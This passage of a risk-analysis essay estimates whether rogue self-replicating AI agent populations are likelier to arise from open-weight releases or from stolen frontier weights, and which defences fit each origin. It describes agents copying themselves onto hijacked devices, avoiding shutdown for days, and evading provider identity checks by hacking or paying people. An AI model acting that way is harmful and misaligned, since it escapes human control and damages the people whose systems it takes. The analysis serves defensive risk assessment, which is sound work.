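0.2 × (1 − 0.99^100) ≈ 0.13, or 13 percent

The error grows with the number of attempts:

| Serious attempts | Chance if independent | Chance with a shared threshold |
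|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 18% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 20% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 20% |

Beyond about a thousand attempts, having more people try makes almost no difference, and success depends almost entirely on whether the models are good enough. The common argument that somebody is bound to succeed because so many people can try is therefore wrong, or at least incomplete.

The 20 percent ceiling is not quite absolute, because a weak population might improve before it dies out. If each attempt with models below the threshold had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, a hundred attempts would add a little under 1 percentage point. Launchers also use different harnesses and attack different machines, so the best-equipped might succeed where most fail. The 20 percent is therefore best read as the chance that at least the better setups are above the threshold.

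### How good the 20 percent is

Zhou and Freeman's tests are the best reason for a higher estimate, since GLM-5.2 completed the whole replication sequence and smaller models may soon match it. Open models will also improve during the year. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier. If that lag holds, the best open model of December 2027 will be about as capable as the frontier models of mid-2027.

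Other details of the same experiments suggest a lower estimate. According to Tom's Hardware, no other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it. The smaller models could ask a larger one for help but could not make meaningful use of that option. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that just getting AI software running took a smaller model 28 to 51 hours and a larger one 71 to 150 hours. At the slowest of these speeds, an agent would have to avoid being shut down for about six days to set up a copy.

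Michael Bailey told Engadget that he expects a real AI botnet to run a small program on each hijacked device and send it instructions from elsewhere in the network. Such a botnet could spread faster than one that copies a whole model to each device, but it would be easier to disable if the instructions came from only a few machines.

Crawley and Tanaka say their theory does not establish whether current populations are near takeoff, and no rogue population is known so far. Anything from 5 to 40 percent seems defensible, which would put open release between about 3 and 25 percent.

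The 13 percent also depends on when open models cross the threshold. If they crossed it only halfway through the year, about 50 of the 100 attempts would come afterward, and the figure would fall to 8 percent.

### Conditions that both origins share

Theft depends on some of the same conditions, because defenders who remove agents quickly raise the threshold for every model. The 50 percent chance of establishment for a stolen model could break down like this:

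- 20 percent: open and frontier models are both above the threshold
- 40 percent: only frontier models are above it
- 40 percent: neither is above it

If a stolen model above the threshold takes hold five times in six, the total is 50 percent. Two-thirds of the theft route's 1 percent then comes from the case where open release cannot start a population. Anyone certain that open models will stay below the threshold all year should therefore consider theft likelier, at about 0.8 percent against almost nothing for open release.

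### Which changes reverse the ranking

The next table starts from 1 percent for theft and 13 percent for open release, and makes one change at a time.

| Change | Theft | Open release | Likelier origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 13% | Open release |
| Better security cuts the chance of theft to 5% | 0.25% | 13% | Open release |
| A theft is certain | 5% | 13% | Open release |
| A wider lag halves the chance that open models are above the threshold | 1% | 6% | Open release |
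| That chance falls to 1% | 1% | 0.6% | Theft |
| Only five serious attempts | 1% | 1% | About even |
| Every thief publishes the weights | 10% | 13% | Open release, narrowly |
| A stolen frontier model is already public | 50% | 13% | Theft |
| Cheaper hosting (80% establishment for theft, 40% chance that open models are above the threshold) | 1.6% | 25% | Open release |

Weight security alone cannot reverse the ranking. Better security would lower the estimate for theft, which is already the smaller of the two. Even if a theft were certain, the chance that it started a rogue population would be only 5 percent, because the thief would usually keep control of the model. Theft would overtake open release if there were about three thefts in the year. A 1 percent chance that a model copies itself out would add half a percentage point.

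A wider lag could reverse the ranking, but only if it cut the chance that open models are above the threshold to less than about 1.6 percent. Such a low chance is hard to achieve because people can keep improving the harnesses for models that are already public. New rules could still affect later models. Mint reports that China has proposed export controls on advanced AI, including agents that can plan and coordinate on their own. If the final rules covered published weights, they could cut off the main source of strong open models.

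An estimate made today should favour open release, but the ranking would reverse if a stolen frontier model were published. Theft and loss of control would already have happened, so only establishment, with its 50 percent chance, would remain uncertain. That figure might be too low, since many people could then try to start a population, though few could afford the hardware.

Cheaper hosting would make a rogue population more likely from either origin. Air and colleagues point out that a capable frontier system might lower its own hardware needs through distillation, by switching to another model, or by running on more efficient software. But theft, unlike open release, would still be limited by its first two steps, which both happen only 2 percent of the time.

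The number of attempts is the weakest input. If only five people a year seriously try, the two origins are about equally likely, and no published count rules out a number that low.

Several moderate changes together can also reverse the ranking. Suppose the chance of theft is 33 percent, 15 percent of thefts end with unowned agents, and 80 percent of those establish themselves. Theft then has a 4 percent chance of starting a rogue population. If open models have only a 10 percent chance of being above the threshold and there are 30 attempts, open release has a 2.6 percent chance. None of these values is unreasonable. But several estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction, so open release remains the better guess.

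### Would a stolen seed do 18 times the harm?

Expected harm is the chance of an event times the harm if it happens. With an 18 percent chance for open releases and a 1 percent chance for stolen weights, a population that starts from stolen weights would have to do 18 times as much harm as one from an open release for the expected harms to be equal. With the shared threshold, it would have to do about 13 times as much.

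Greater skill alone probably does not make a difference that large. In the earlier example of ten-hour tasks, a model stolen six months before release succeeded about six times as often as the best open model. To make up the rest, its agents would have to be more numerous, last longer or choose much more damaging tasks. They need large servers, which makes it harder for them to be numerous or last long.

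Counting agents can mislead, though. Centrum.cz reports Anthropic's estimate that a botnet the size of Kimwolf, running 133,000 copies of a small model, would have at most the computing power of about 40 H100s. At the ratios assumed earlier for a trillion-parameter model, 40 H100s would run 140 frontier agents. One or two racks of stolen servers could thus match the computing power of some two million household devices while running a better model.

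In dollars, the gap looks possible but large. If a population from an open release did $10 billion of damage, roughly as much as NotPetya, one from stolen weights would need to do about $130 billion to $180 billion. IBTimes UK reports that Amodei thinks the internet takeover he warned of could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. That would be enough, but he was describing agents more capable than those of mid-2026, and open models may reach the same level some months later.

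Most populations would do far less. Engadget reports that Sony put its own loss from Mirai, a 2016 botnet of household devices, at about $2.7 million in net revenue. If a typical open-weight population did only that much, a stolen model could do 18 times the harm with one successful ransomware campaign. But attackers don't need a stolen model to do serious damage. thezvi reports in *AI #193* that a hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance cost it billions.

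Rare disasters could decide the comparison. Suppose a typical population from either origin does $1 billion of harm, but one in ten populations from stolen weights does $200 billion. The average for stolen weights is then about $21 billion, which is above the break-even point. The *AI 2027* rogue replication scenario has a similar jump in harm. Its first rogue agents hack about as well as human professionals, but they fail in most attacks on infrastructure and cannot give terrorists much help with weapons of mass destruction. The harm jumps with Agent-2 because Ånestrand made that model able to give terrorists such help.

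For fraud, extortion and ordinary hacking, a stolen seed probably would not do 13 or 18 times as much harm as an open one. It could do far more than that if, for example, the frontier model could help build a biological weapon and no open model could, but only until open models caught up. Open release therefore probably accounts for more of the everyday harm, while theft may account for more of the risk of catastrophe.

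### What experts have published

Published estimates that give a probability for each origin are hard to find. The closest to a direct comparison is the *AI 2027* rogue replication scenario, which comes with a separate forecast of how the first wave might begin. The scenario puts open release first, which reflects a judgement about what is likely, but it doesn't estimate how much likelier open release is than theft.

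Other experts have addressed only part of this question. Air and colleagues think people with few resources may soon be able to launch self-replicating agents, while a rogue frontier system would first have to get its weights out or recreate them. Their comparison supports the ranking here but leaves out the case where a person steals frontier weights and publishes them.

Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that the open model is the more urgent problem because nobody logs what attackers do with it. Criminals could already trick a company's model into helping them, but the company's records might later expose their methods and targets. This is a good argument about hacking in general, but it doesn't settle the comparison with theft, because a thief who ran Mythos on private servers would leave no records with Anthropic either.

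### Matching defences to origins

Some defences act on only one of the two chains. Others make it harder for any population to grow.

| Defence | Effect on theft | Effect on open release |
|---|---|---|
| Weight security, including controls on staff | Fewer thefts and leaks | None |
| Decisions not to publish a model | None | Keeps later, stronger models out of circulation |
| Limits on distillation | Little | Longer lag |
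| Checks by compute providers | Strong, because large models need large servers | Weaker, because small models fit on hijacked machines |
| Patching and better passwords | Fewer easy targets | Fewer easy targets |
| Detection and removal | Higher loss rate | Higher loss rate |

On the figures above, perfect weight security would remove 1 percentage point of risk in the year. A worldwide stop to new releases would remove about 6 points if half of the chance that open models are above the threshold comes from models already public. Better patching and faster removal would remove about as much if they halved the chance that open models are above the threshold. They would also protect against stolen models and would not require every country to agree. The 1-point figure understates the value of weight security if theft carries most of the risk of catastrophe.

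The table leaves out safeguards inside the model because, as Chris Canal told Engadget, nothing robust yet stops an open-weight model from acting as a worm.

A frontier developer's security can also affect open release. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses a model's earlier work. The flaw let researchers at the security company Xint move records of a model's reasoning from one model to another, and it could have made distillation cheaper. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the testing company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 may be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond, and the claim remains unproven. If it were true, protecting those two models' weights would not have been enough to keep their abilities out of an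 open release.

Crawley and Tanaka propose that developers increase the number of agents they run together only gradually, and test each larger group before going further. This could help a company that runs agents on its own servers, but not once the weights are public or stolen, because the developer no longer decides how many agents run.

Many of the defences that work against both open and stolen models are old. Engadget reports that during the Mirai outbreak, internet providers told customers that their devices were infected and limited them to a short list of safe websites, to great effect. Britain now bans easily guessed default passwords on connected devices. Such measures work against any agent that needs poorly secured machines, but a stolen frontier model would be better than an open one at finding other ways in.

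Checks by providers matter most for agents that rent compute. In the *AI 2027* scenario, governments require thorough identity checks, but agents get around them by hacking, stealing identities or paying people to sign up for them. Providers also resist the checks because rogue agents are good customers. A rule that compensated providers for reporting suspicious agents and punished them for keeping quiet would address that problem better than identity checks alone. It would also give a provider that found stolen weights on its servers less reason to sell them.
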